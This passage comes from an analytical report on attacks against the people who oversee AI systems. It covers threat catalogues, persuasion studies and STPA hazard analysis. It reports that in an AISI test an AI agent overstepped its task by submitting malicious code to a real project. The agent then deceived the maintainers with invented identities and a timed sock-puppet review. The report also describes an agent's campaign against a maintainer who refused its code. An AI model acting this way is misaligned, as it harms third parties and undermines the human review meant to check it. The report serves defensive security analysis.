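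Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and used models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator claimed to have supervised it very little, usually replying "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported comments. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why the agent kept running for days afterwards.

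The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the combative lines had appeared. The operator may have written an aggressive character, or the agent may have made it more aggressive over time by editing the file.

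Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human did everything while posing as an AI. His estimates rest partly on a statement that nobody can verify. Willison also thought an OpenClaw agent might behave like this unprompted, but noted that a user could easily tell it to. Who directed the attack makes little difference to the reviewer under attack, but the uncertainty means this case may not belong in a count of how often agents do this on their own.

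### Fake reviewers during a UK government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had transcripts of what its own agents did in July 2026, so there is much less doubt about who was responsible. AISI had asked the agents to break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The split of runs in the third column follows from these totals.

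| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the task. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, the agent then tried to get the code approved by emailing both maintainers under invented names. After someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied this from its first account and used a second to post a supposedly independent review in support. A summary of its reasoning shows it planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so they would not look coordinated. The sequence resembles the suspected campaign against Collin, but it took about a day and a half.

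A human maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public tested it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately made the test permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Ordinary users do not get this combination. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering. Some prompts also contained an error that made the task look impossible within its intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without it.

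These conditions make it harder to say what the incident reveals about the models. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than the fake reviewers, since the task did not require deceiving a stranger. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful. He suspects the behaviour is hard to train away.

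### Did the agent treat its targets as real people?

The model's main fault was misreading the situation if it thought the maintainers were characters in a simulation, but if it thought they were real people, it was willing to deceive them to finish a task. AISI's first report called the evidence mixed and said the institute could not be certain when the agent understood its actions were real.

AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. These results weaken the excuse that the model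 thought it was only a test. They also make its written reasoning a poor guide to why it acted, both for investigators and for anyone monitoring it.

The analyses published in October 2026 came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. AISI has said it intends to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

### Could an AI talk a reviewer round?

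The fake reviewers failed, but AI models can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

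The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than a chat on an unrelated subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, had done hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

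The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

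A trained reviewer should be harder to persuade than these participants. They were giving opinions on government policy, so they had no test to run and lost nothing by changing their answers. A code reviewer can run the code, ask a colleague or leave the request unanswered, and she may have to repair the damage if she is wrong. Knowledge helped slightly in the experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less-informed ones. But knowing about a policy is not much like having professional training, and the doctors who accepted flawed diagnoses in the trial described earlier show that training has limits too.

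Other differences favour the agent. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But an attacker needs a reviewer to stay persuaded only until she clicks "approve", so this fading does not protect her. An agent can also support a bad change with more claims than she has time to check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-argue skilled people, but they did not test reviewers or measure how often an agent would win an approval.

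### How much can two incidents tell us?

Neither incident shows how often agents pressure reviewers. Agents have submitted an unknown number of pull requests, and Shambaugh's case became known because he recognised the agent and wrote about it. A maintainer who gave in to a fake reviewer might never realise there was anything to report.

An overall rate of 8%, from 10 of AISI's 122 runs, would be misleading because nine of those ten runs used the same model and the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The clean record of the five other models is only weakly reassuring, because an agent that misbehaved in 5% of runs would still have about a one in ten chance of completing 44 runs without incident.

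Anthropic reran the original transcript from a particular point. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these reruns, against 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 was therefore likely to attack once it had reached that point, but the reruns can't show how often an agent would get there in ordinary work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour. The scan could support a better estimate of how often such behaviour occurs, though only in tests.

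The maintainer's refusal is good reason for some confidence in human review. People recognised the code as malicious even though the agent had false identities and an apparently independent endorsement. AISI's own monitoring triggered an alert only because of unusual network traffic, after the agent had submitted the code.

But AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal is weak evidence that the next reviewer would also refuse, since a single refusal would be unsurprising even if maintainers refused half of such requests. If they refused 95%, and each decided independently, an agent that approached ten projects would have about a 40% chance of at least one approval.

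Shambaugh's refusal adds little to this evidence, because he refused before the pressure began and did not have to spot hidden malicious code. He could also rely on a rule that applied whatever the agent argued. Collin was largely on his own when the complaints about XZ arrived, and he gave in. The backdoor was discovered only because an engineer outside the project investigated a half-second delay.

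## Which attacks on people do AI threat catalogues cover, and why are others missing?

Security teams often use a threat catalogue as a checklist, deciding which entries could apply to their AI system and testing for those. If the catalogue has no entry for misleading the person who approves an agent's actions, a team may overlook that attack when testing.

People appear in catalogue entries for different reasons, so searching for the word "human" won't show whether a catalogue covers such attacks. One entry may describe the accounts clerk from the earlier invoice example as a way into the company's network, because an attacker could trick her into opening a malicious file. Another may describe her as a victim, because a compromised tool could leak her bank details. A third may use her as a safeguard by recommending that a person confirm each payment. A fourth may cover attacks on that safeguard,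 in which someone deceives, overloads, bribes or threatens her to get a false invoice through.

A catalogue entry covers an attack on an overseer only if it treats the overseer as a safeguard under attack. An overseer can be both a safeguard and a way in. For example, an attacker who tricks a clerk out of her password so that he can approve his own invoice uses her to gain access and defeats a safeguard at the same time. But a general entry on phishing doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't lead an analyst to think about approvals. An entry on switching off the approval step doesn't qualify either, because the attacker removes the check without targeting the person who performs it.

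### How the catalogues compare

The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and lists 37 mitigations. The American standards institute NIST published its own taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in 2025. OWASP has a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and two lists for agents, *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* and the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, has published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail.

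| Catalogue | Version and date | Entries that treat a person as a safeguard under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026.07, July 2026 | Flooding analysts and approvers; making false output look trustworthy; hiding changes from users |
| NIST AI 100-2 | E2025, March 2025 | None |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2025 edition, November 2024 | None, though it discusses overreliance under misinformation |
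| OWASP Agentic AI threats | Version 1.0, February 2025 | Overwhelming the human in the loop; human manipulation |
| Microsoft taxonomy of agent failures | First version, April 2025 | Human-in-the-loop bypass |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 edition, December 2025 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |

All three lists written specifically for agents pass the test, probably because an agent stops to ask for permission. Anyone who describes how an agent works therefore has to mention the person who answers, whereas an image classifier can be described without mentioning anybody.

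NIST's taxonomy is the clearest example of a catalogue built around the model. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. People appear in it mainly as victims, such as the user of a chatbot that reads a web page containing hidden instructions. Labellers barely appear, because the taxonomy treats control over training labels as a capability that an attacker either has or lacks. This is a sensible way to study how much damage bad labels do, but it doesn't cover how the attacker gained that control.

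### What ATLAS covers

The ATLAS entry that most clearly passes the test is "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data" (AML.T0046). An attacker sends junk data that increases the number of detections, so analysts waste time reviewing and correcting the results. The attacker may also flood agents with minor events or actions that need a person's approval. The entry dates from 2021, but MITRE added the approvers later. A 2024 copy of the catalogue kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, still mentions only the analysts.

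MITRE describes the harm from such a flood as wasted time, but in the earlier bank example, the missed frauds mattered more. A manager who read the ATLAS entry might budget for extra hours of review without asking which harmful items her team had missed.

Other entries cover attempts to mislead the user. An attacker can make an LLM's answer appear more trustworthy, for example by inventing citations or changing the recommended next steps. He can also edit the user's chat history to hide what he has done. According to MITRE, chat programs often load the history only when the user opens a conversation, so she may not see messages inserted after that. An entry from July 2026 covers tools whose descriptions contain malicious instructions. The agent may receive a fuller description than its user interface displays, so a human reviewer may see only part of the instructions, or none.

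ATLAS also has an entry, "Erode AI Model Integrity", for attacks that feed a reliable model misleading inputs so that people gradually lose confidence in it. MITRE again describes the harm as wasted time and money, as the targeted organisation tries to repair the system and does its work by hand, but doesn't mention the mistakes people make when they stop using a tool that was more accurate than they are.

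Two entries from March 2026 describe attacks that exploit how people decide what to check. In one, the attacker publishes a harmless software component, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases a malicious update. MITRE notes that people often examine a component more closely when they first consider using it. In the other, the attacker builds a good reputation through real projects and contributions so that later work passes both human and automated checks. The XZ Utils backdoor followed much the same pattern.

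Several other entries describe ways around human approval. An attacker can change an agent's settings so that it no longer asks for permission, or start their own agent with user interaction disabled. They can also get an agent to open another application indirectly, which may avoid the usual confirmation. These attacks bypass the approval step in software, so the approver never receives a request and isn't deceived. A company still has to prevent them before it can rely on its approvers.

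The table compares the attacks described in earlier sections with the closest entry in ATLAS.

| Attack | Closest ATLAS entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a wrong output on a case the overseer rarely checks | Evade AI Model | Which outputs people check |
| Making a wrong answer persuasive | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | Little |
| Making people distrust a sound system | Erode AI Model Integrity | Mistakes people make without the system |
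| Flooding reviewers with alerts or requests | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Harmful items that reviewers miss |
| Misdescribing an action in an approval request | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions | The approval screen itself |
| Tampering with a scan to fool both the doctor and the AI | Craft Adversarial Data | Changes meant to mislead the person too |
| Deceiving, bribing or threatening labellers | Training Data Poisoning | How the attacker gets people to change labels |
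| Sending content reviewers mass false reports | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Reports from users rather than detections by the AI |
| Pressuring a maintainer to accept code | Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM | Approval, rather than information, as the attacker's goal |

Much of the research on fooling AI models assumes that a person would still interpret the altered data correctly. The row on tampered scans doesn't fit that assumption, because an attacker who adds a tumour to a scan wants the doctor to see it. MITRE's definition allows for exceptions, but its typical attacker limits his changes so that a person sees the data as if nobody had altered it. For example, a model misreads a picture that a human would still recognise.

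The entry on poisoned training data is broad enough to include corrupted labellers. MITRE says an attacker may alter labels or manipulate the collection of feedback, possibly after gaining access to the training pipeline. In earlier versions of ATLAS, MITRE also warned that an attacker could change the labels produced by an outside labelling service. An analyst could file the bribery of labellers here, but one who hadn't already thought of bribery would probably look at passwords and file permissions instead.

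ATLAS changes quickly, so these gaps may not last. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A partnership with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks has helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents.

### Human approval as a remedy

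ATLAS also advises companies to have a person approve an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them, as a defence against attacks ("Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions", AML.M0029). Three other ATLAS mitigations recommend approval or confirmation for risky actions.

MITRE links the mitigation to three techniques, in which an attacker uses an agent's tools to carry out actions, steal data or destroy it. For each, MITRE explains that user confirmation can prevent tools from running automatically. This is true, but the tools still run if the user approves them. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, most of the people asked to confirm a dangerous command allowed it.

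In this mitigation, MITRE notes that frequent approval is expensive but doesn't warn that it could make approvers less careful. It recommends matching the amount of oversight to the possible consequences, with little for minor, repetitive tasks and several approvers from different organisations for the most serious ones. This would also reduce fatigue and make bribery harder.

The flooding entry describes how an attacker can overload the people that the human-approval mitigation depends on. Neither entry refers to the other, so a company could adopt human approval on MITRE's advice without learning from that page that the same catalogue lists an attack on it.

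ATLAS also limits training to attacks that use people as a way into a system, and doesn't extend it to attempts to mislead reviewers. MITRE links the "User Training" mitigation to six techniques, all of which involve running malicious files or falling for phishing. It doesn't link the mitigation to the entries on flooded reviewers or on output made to look trustworthy.

In July 2026, MITRE added a mitigation that comes closer to treating the overseer as a target. It advises companies to run regular red-team exercises, in which testers imitate attackers, and to cover user interfaces, human workflows and the role of human oversight. A team that followed this advice would test its approvers. However, MITRE links the exercises to techniques such as prompt injection and data poisoning, not to the flooding of reviewers, so the testers would have to work out for themselves how to attack the human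 workflow.

### Overreliance in OWASP's lists

OWASP once listed overreliance separately in its Top 10 for LLM applications. The entry was number nine in the 2023 edition and covered people or systems that depended on a model's output without enough oversight. Most of it concerned ordinary mistakes, such as a developer trusting insecure code written by a model. But in one scenario, an attacker exploited a news organisation's reliance on a model by feeding the model misleading information.

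In the 2025 edition, "Misinformation" took over ninth place. OWASP still discussed overreliance, but as something that makes false output more harmful. The change makes sense for developers, who can do more about what their model produces than about how much users trust it, but it also shifts attention from the person to the output. An analyst working from the newer title is likely to ask how often the model is wrong, but she also needs to know which wrong answers people will accept.

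Even in 2023, overreliance counted as a weakness, not an attack. A tester who treats it as a weakness is likely to sample the system's normal errors. As the invoice example showed, the result can badly understate the danger from errors an attacker chooses.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition on 3 August 2026, with updated rankings and wider coverage based on thousands of real incidents. In the announcement, OWASP doesn't say what has happened to overreliance, but it does say that the new edition maps its risks to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, where readers can at least find an entry on human trust.

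### The lists written for agents

OWASP's February 2025 list of agentic threats includes "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which an attacker exploits the limits of human attention to make a reviewer decide hastily. The attacker's aim is to get something approved rather than just to waste the reviewer's time. Another entry, "Human Manipulation", covers attackers who use an agent to influence a person who trusts it.

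OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" as ASI09. People may trust an agent because it writes fluently and sounds like an expert, and an attacker who controls the agent can use this trust to steer their decisions. OWASP points out that the person then takes the final step, so the records may show an ordinary human decision with no sign of the agent's part in it. If an accounts clerk approves a false invoice because a compromised assistant recommended it, the log will show only that she approved it.

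OWASP's point about logs may partly explain why incidents are so hard to find. An investigator who sees an authorised payment by an authorised employee has no technical break-in to look for, and may blame the loss on carelessness. ASI09 is a reason to examine what the employee saw before approving the payment.

Microsoft's taxonomy lists "human-in-the-loop bypass" as a security failure. Its safety failures include cases where people receive too little intelligible information to give meaningful consent. An approval request that shows a command the user can't understand would be an example. The taxonomy is useful because it covers approvals that fail without an attacker. But an attacker can also cause this failure by choosing an action whose effects are hard to describe.

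Together, these entries considerably narrow the gap in coverage of attacks on overseers. In early 2024, ATLAS covered the flooding of analysts, and OWASP's 2023 list covered overreliance. By the end of 2025, there were also entries on flooding approvers, manipulating users and exploiting trust, each with a title that mentions people.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides the subject in a similar way, although it is a law rather than a threat catalogue. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, which it names. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The AI-specific attacks it lists are poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and the exploitation of flaws in the model.

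Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers making overseers aware of their own possible automation bias, and Article 15 covers attacks on data, models and inputs. Neither article mentions that an attacker might exploit the bias. A provider could therefore warn overseers about automation bias and test the model against altered inputs without ever testing whether an altered input gets past a real overseer.

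Article 15 could be read more broadly. It also requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and its list of AI-specific attacks isn't presented as complete. A regulator could argue that a misleading approval screen is such a vulnerability, since the screen is part of the system. It would be harder to argue that an underpaid or frightened reviewer is one, because the Act defines an AI system as machine-based.

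Article 14 contains one rule that would make an attack on an overseer harder. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. An attacker would have to corrupt both people, though he might still mislead them by altering the image they both rely on.

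### Why are the other attacks missing?

Threat catalogues rarely include reasons for their omissions. Their scope statements support some explanations, but others have to be inferred from the entries.

Many authors define an attack by its effect on a model. NIST's title limits its catalogue to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. NIST therefore omits attacks that target the person using the model and leave the model itself unaffected.

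This explanation is only partly right for ATLAS. Some of its tactics are defined narrowly. MITRE describes "Defense Evasion", for example, as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which leaves out detection by people. But Cunningham and Dotter describe the whole catalogue as covering attacks on "AI-enabled systems", and the new red-team mitigation includes human workflows in the complete system. Attacks on overseers are therefore within ATLAS's stated scope, even where it has no entry for them.

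Another possible reason is that AI catalogue authors leave social engineering to general catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK. Cunningham and Dotter give some support for this explanation. They call traditional cybersecurity models essential and say ATLAS exists because those models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

ATT&CK does cover many attacks on people. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), added in April as technique T1684, includes persuading people to approve changes, hand over information or follow an attacker's instructions. It also mentions scare tactics, such as threatening people with consequences if they refuse. Its suggested detection methods include looking for approvals at unusual hours and for unusual financial approvals soon after a suspicious message. A company could use the same checks to protect the people who approve an AI agent's actions.

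But the entry was written for ordinary office systems. It doesn't mention bribery or discuss people who judge an AI's output. A fake team leader who gives labellers a false instruction is trying to get wrong answers from honest people, rather than access, information or the installation of software. An analyst could interpret the entry broadly enough to include him, but it would do little to help her find the attack or recognise the damage.

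ATLAS also covers some social engineering itself, with entries for phishing and impersonation that refer to the corresponding ATT&CK techniques. The two catalogues seem likely to overlap more in future, since MITRE says that version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, adds techniques that focus on AI. Their division of labour can't explain why ATLAS includes tricking a developer into loading a malicious model but not tricking a labeller into marking a harmful answer as good.

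ATLAS' rules count against a third explanation, that catalogues accept only attacks someone has demonstrated. Those rules set a fairly low bar. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a maturity level, the lowest of which, "Feasible", it defines as shown to work in a research or academic setting. MITRE gives the flooding of reviewers this rating, so an entry doesn't need a real incident behind it.

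The levels also don't always match the evidence. MITRE rates phishing with deepfakes as only "Feasible", although the entry's references include a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering company Arup. An analyst who filtered out the least mature techniques would miss both the flooding of reviewers and an attack that criminals have reportedly used.

Lack of evidence may still explain some gaps. Researchers have tested two attacks on human participants, persuasive explanations and errors chosen to reduce trust, and both seem to meet the standard for "Feasible". The evidence on bribed or threatened labellers is thinner, so an editor could reasonably wait for a public case or a direct study before adding an entry.

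Attacks on people are much harder to test than attacks on models, which probably also discourages security teams from contributing them to the catalogues, though no catalogue gives this as a reason. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on automated scripts that imitate attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. A script can send a chatbot the same malicious text a thousand times overnight, while Anthropic's test of approval requests needed more than a thousand paid testers. Researchers who study people must usually also obtain ethical approval and explain any deception afterwards.

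Finally, authors may overlook the overseer as a target because they think of her as a remedy. This is also an inference, since no author would state it as a policy. The best evidence is in ATLAS, where human approval and the flooding of approvers appear in separate entries that don't refer to each other. Cunningham and Dotter also write that agents create new risks because they act with reduced human oversight. The concern is fair, but someone who thinks there is too little oversight will naturally recommend more of it, and may not ask how an attacker would respond.

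This last explanation doesn't require anyone to have been careless. A mitigation is meant to give companies something they can do about an attack, and human approval is often a good option. Working out how each mitigation could fail is a separate job, which security engineers already do for technical defences. In ATLAS, the entry on limiting how many requests a user can send includes a warning that attackers may evade the limits by switching accounts or using stolen logins, but the entry on human approval has no similar warning.

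### Should a catalogue stay narrow?

There are good reasons not to include every attack on a person in a catalogue of AI threats. Criminals bribe and threaten employees in every industry, and their methods hardly change when the employee reviews an AI's decisions. If ATLAS had an entry on bribing labellers, someone could ask for entries on bribing cleaners, landlords and security guards. A catalogue with no clear boundary would be harder to maintain, and its advice might conflict with that of another catalogue describing the same technique.

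A narrow list is also easier to act on. A developer who reads about prompt injection can change her software the same day, but she can't raise wages at a supplier in another country. Security experts may also be poorly qualified to write about fatigue, fear or loyalty. A short entry telling companies to "train users" could do harm if it made them think they had dealt with the problem.

These arguments justify a boundary, but one that leaves out overseers is hard to defend. A labeller's judgement, unlike a cleaner's, becomes part of the system. If someone corrupts a labeller, the model may learn the wrong behaviour even though every server and password remains secure. A catalogue could include an attack on a person only when the AI-enabled system relies on that person's judgement. That rule would exclude the security guards who misused Meta's account-recovery tool and include a content reviewer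 whose decisions retrain a filter.

ATLAS already uses cross-references to handle overlap with ATT&CK, so duplication is a smaller problem than it seems. Its phishing entry points to the general technique in ATT&CK and describes what AI changes, such as cloned voices and chatbots that can hold a conversation with the victim. An entry on deceiving labellers could likewise refer to ATT&CK for impersonation and explain only what is different, such as how a false instruction makes all the labellers agree.

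The case for including attacks on human reviewers is strongest when the catalogue itself recommends human approval. A company that follows this advice makes the reviewer part of its defences, and will reasonably expect the catalogue to list the known attacks on reviewers.

### What the newer lists still lack

The newer lists mainly describe a user who talks to an agent and decides whether to trust it. That description fits a developer who approves commands or a clerk who accepts a recommendation, but it fits other overseers less well because many of them never deal with an agent.

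Labellers are the clearest example of this gap in the catalogues. ASI09 concerns trust between a person and an agent, but a labeller who receives a false instruction is trusting her team leader rather than an agent. The catalogues record the result as poisoned data. They give an analyst little help with questions that matter to a labelling supplier, such as who can change the guidelines, how a worker can check that a message is genuine, and whether an outsider could find out who labels which items.

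The catalogues cover attacks on content reviewers slightly better. A flood of posts that trigger an automated filter fits the ATLAS entry on junk data, and the OWASP entry on overwhelmed humans describes what might happen to the reviewers. But none of the entries discussed here covers an organised group that reports a journalist's harmless posts, because the group is making bad-faith complaints through the normal form rather than attacking the AI system or flooding it with detections. The entries also don't cover the exposure of reviewers' identities, which Facebook once caused by accident.

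AI threat catalogues scatter attacks on displays across several entries, which cover invented citations, edited chat histories and tool descriptions that hide instructions from a reviewer. They have no general entry for making an overseer's screen differ from the system's real state, like the one on manipulation of view in ATT&CK's section on industrial control systems. An analyst may therefore miss display attacks that involve neither a chatbot nor a tool, such as a falsified risk score, a misleading explanation map or a queue that puts the worst case last.

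MITRE could close part of the gap with small changes to existing entries, without adding a new category. It could add to the entry on flooding that reviewers may miss harmful items as well as lose time. It could link the human-approval mitigation to that entry and add a warning that people approve most of what they see. In the entry on poisoned training data, it could list deceiving, bribing and threatening labellers as ways to change labels. These changes would alert analysts who hadn't thought to look for such attacks.

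## How can hazard analysis include an attacker who targets people?

Hazard analysis starts with a loss the organisation can't accept, whereas a threat catalogue starts with known attacks. The analyst identifies who or what has to act correctly to prevent the loss. If that includes a person, the analysis covers them even if nobody has ever recorded an attack on someone in their job.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the plane forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The pilots'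 action would have been right if their belief about the reversers had been true.

Analysts using STPA already look for false beliefs that arise by accident. An attacker who deceives an overseer tries to create such beliefs on purpose, so STPA needs only modest changes to cover this kind of attack.

### The steps of STPA

Take the accounts clerk from the earlier example, who approves invoices that an AI tool has matched to purchase orders. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as the company losing money or a supplier stopping deliveries. She then lists the hazards that could lead to them:

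- **H-1:** the payment system is about to pay money that the company does not owe.
- **H-2:** a genuine invoice remains unpaid after its due date.

The second hazard covers attacks that make the clerk distrust a reliable tool. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes. "The clerk is distracted" would not belong on the list because it is one possible cause of H-1, and naming it this early could lead the analyst to overlook other causes.

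Next, she draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The finance manager sets the clerk's rules and targets, and the clerk approves or refuses payments. The clerk sees the invoice, the tool's match and its explanation, while the manager sees how many invoices are waiting. Drawing the diagram can expose a problem, such as a person who has to decide without the information they need, or one who receives warnings but can't act on them. An arrow means only that someone can send a command or a report, not that anyone will obey the command or that the report will be true.

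The third step is to find unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could cause a hazard.

| Type | Unsafe approval by the clerk | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | She does not approve a genuine invoice that is due | H-2 |
| Given | She approves an invoice for goods nobody ordered | H-1 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | She approves a payment before anyone has confirmed the supplier's new bank details | H-1 |
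| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Her standing approval for a supplier stays active after a criminal takes over its account | H-1 |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time. A single click has no duration, but a "don't ask again" setting does.

Each entry describes the true situation and leaves out what the clerk believes. The analyst considers her beliefs in the fourth step, when writing loss scenarios that explain how the unsafe action could happen. The clerk may have received false information, misread or ignored true information, received it too late, or had no way to get it. Her procedure may be wrong, or someone above her may have given an unsafe instruction. The analyst also looks for cases where the clerk decides correctly but the system does something else, such as paying an invoice she refused or changing an amount after she approved it.

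STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may not work in the situation at hand. This rule suits attacks particularly well because, as in the earlier invoice example, a safeguard that works in most ordinary cases may fail in the cases an attacker chooses.

### What did the person believe, and why?

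Basic STPA leads the analyst to the clerk but doesn't help much to explain why she might approve a false invoice. France makes this criticism in *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 master's thesis at MIT, and proposes an extension for human controllers. The extension aims to explain why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person who takes it. In *Engineering for Humans*, a conference paper, France and Thomas (2017) applied it to the pilots of Air France 447, which stalled over the Atlantic in 2009.

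The analyst asks how the person chose the action, what she believed about the system, and how she came to believe it. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) works through an example from a collaboration between General Motors and MIT, in which a car is parking itself, the computer doesn't react to an obstacle, and the driver doesn't brake.

The driver could be wrong about the system's state, if she thinks the parking system is on when it has switched itself off. She could also be wrong about its behaviour, if she thinks it will brake by itself, or about the surroundings, if she hasn't seen the obstacle or doesn't realise that it is in the car's path. The analyst then asks how each belief arose. If the system switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change, or noticed it without understanding what it meant. These two problems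 need different remedies, since a louder signal would help only if she missed the change.

A driver with correct beliefs might still not brake because she doesn't know that she can use the brake while the system is on, is trying to switch the system off instead, or is still waiting for it to react. An analyst who looked only for false beliefs would miss these cases.

Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who wrongly believes the path is clear from one who knows she is unsure and may therefore check. An attacker therefore gains more by making overseers confident in a false belief than by making them unsure, unless he wants them to stop or delay something.

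The researchers compared four versions of the parking system. In the least automated version, which only steered, they identified 42 unsafe actions by the driver and 5 by the computer. In the most automated, which also braked, changed gear, accelerated and responded to objects, they identified 44 by the driver and 28 by the computer. These counts depend partly on how finely the analysts divided the actions, so they don't measure risk. But they do show that automating more of a task doesn't necessarily reduce the number of ways the person supervising it can act unsafely.

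### Adding an attacker

William Young and Nancy Leveson adapted STPA for security as STPA-Sec. It starts, like STPA, with the losses and the system states that could lead to them, and it includes deliberate causes among the loss scenarios. Security teams often start instead with possible attackers and how to stop them. A company can't control who wants to steal from it, but it has some control over whether a forged order can lead to a payment. Leveson and Thomas make a similar point about a nuclear plant, whose engineers can't control the wind but can control whether radioactive material escapes.

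In the handbook, including security changes the analysis little until the fourth step, when the analyst also asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose each piece of information, and whether the adversary could introduce a flaw into the way a controller makes decisions. The first question suits a wheel-speed sensor better than a clerk, because an attacker can overwhelm a clerk with harmless invoices without tampering with anything, or use a threat to make her afraid to act on accurate information.

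To apply both extensions to a person at once, the analyst can ask who could make each of the person's beliefs or sources of information false, late or excessive, or make it difficult or risky to act on.

| What the clerk relies on | False | Late | Excessive | Costly to act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's match and explanation | Text hidden in an invoice changes the explanation | An invoice arrives just before the payment deadline | Many harmless invoices trigger warnings | A supposed supplier complains to her manager after every refusal |
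| The supplier's bank details | A forged letter announces a new account | The real supplier's warning arrives after the payment | Frequent changes make checking them a formality | A caller threatens legal action over any delay |
| Her manager's instructions | An impostor says small invoices need no check | Someone holds back a genuine fraud warning | Conflicting messages leave her guessing | A corrupt manager punishes slow work |

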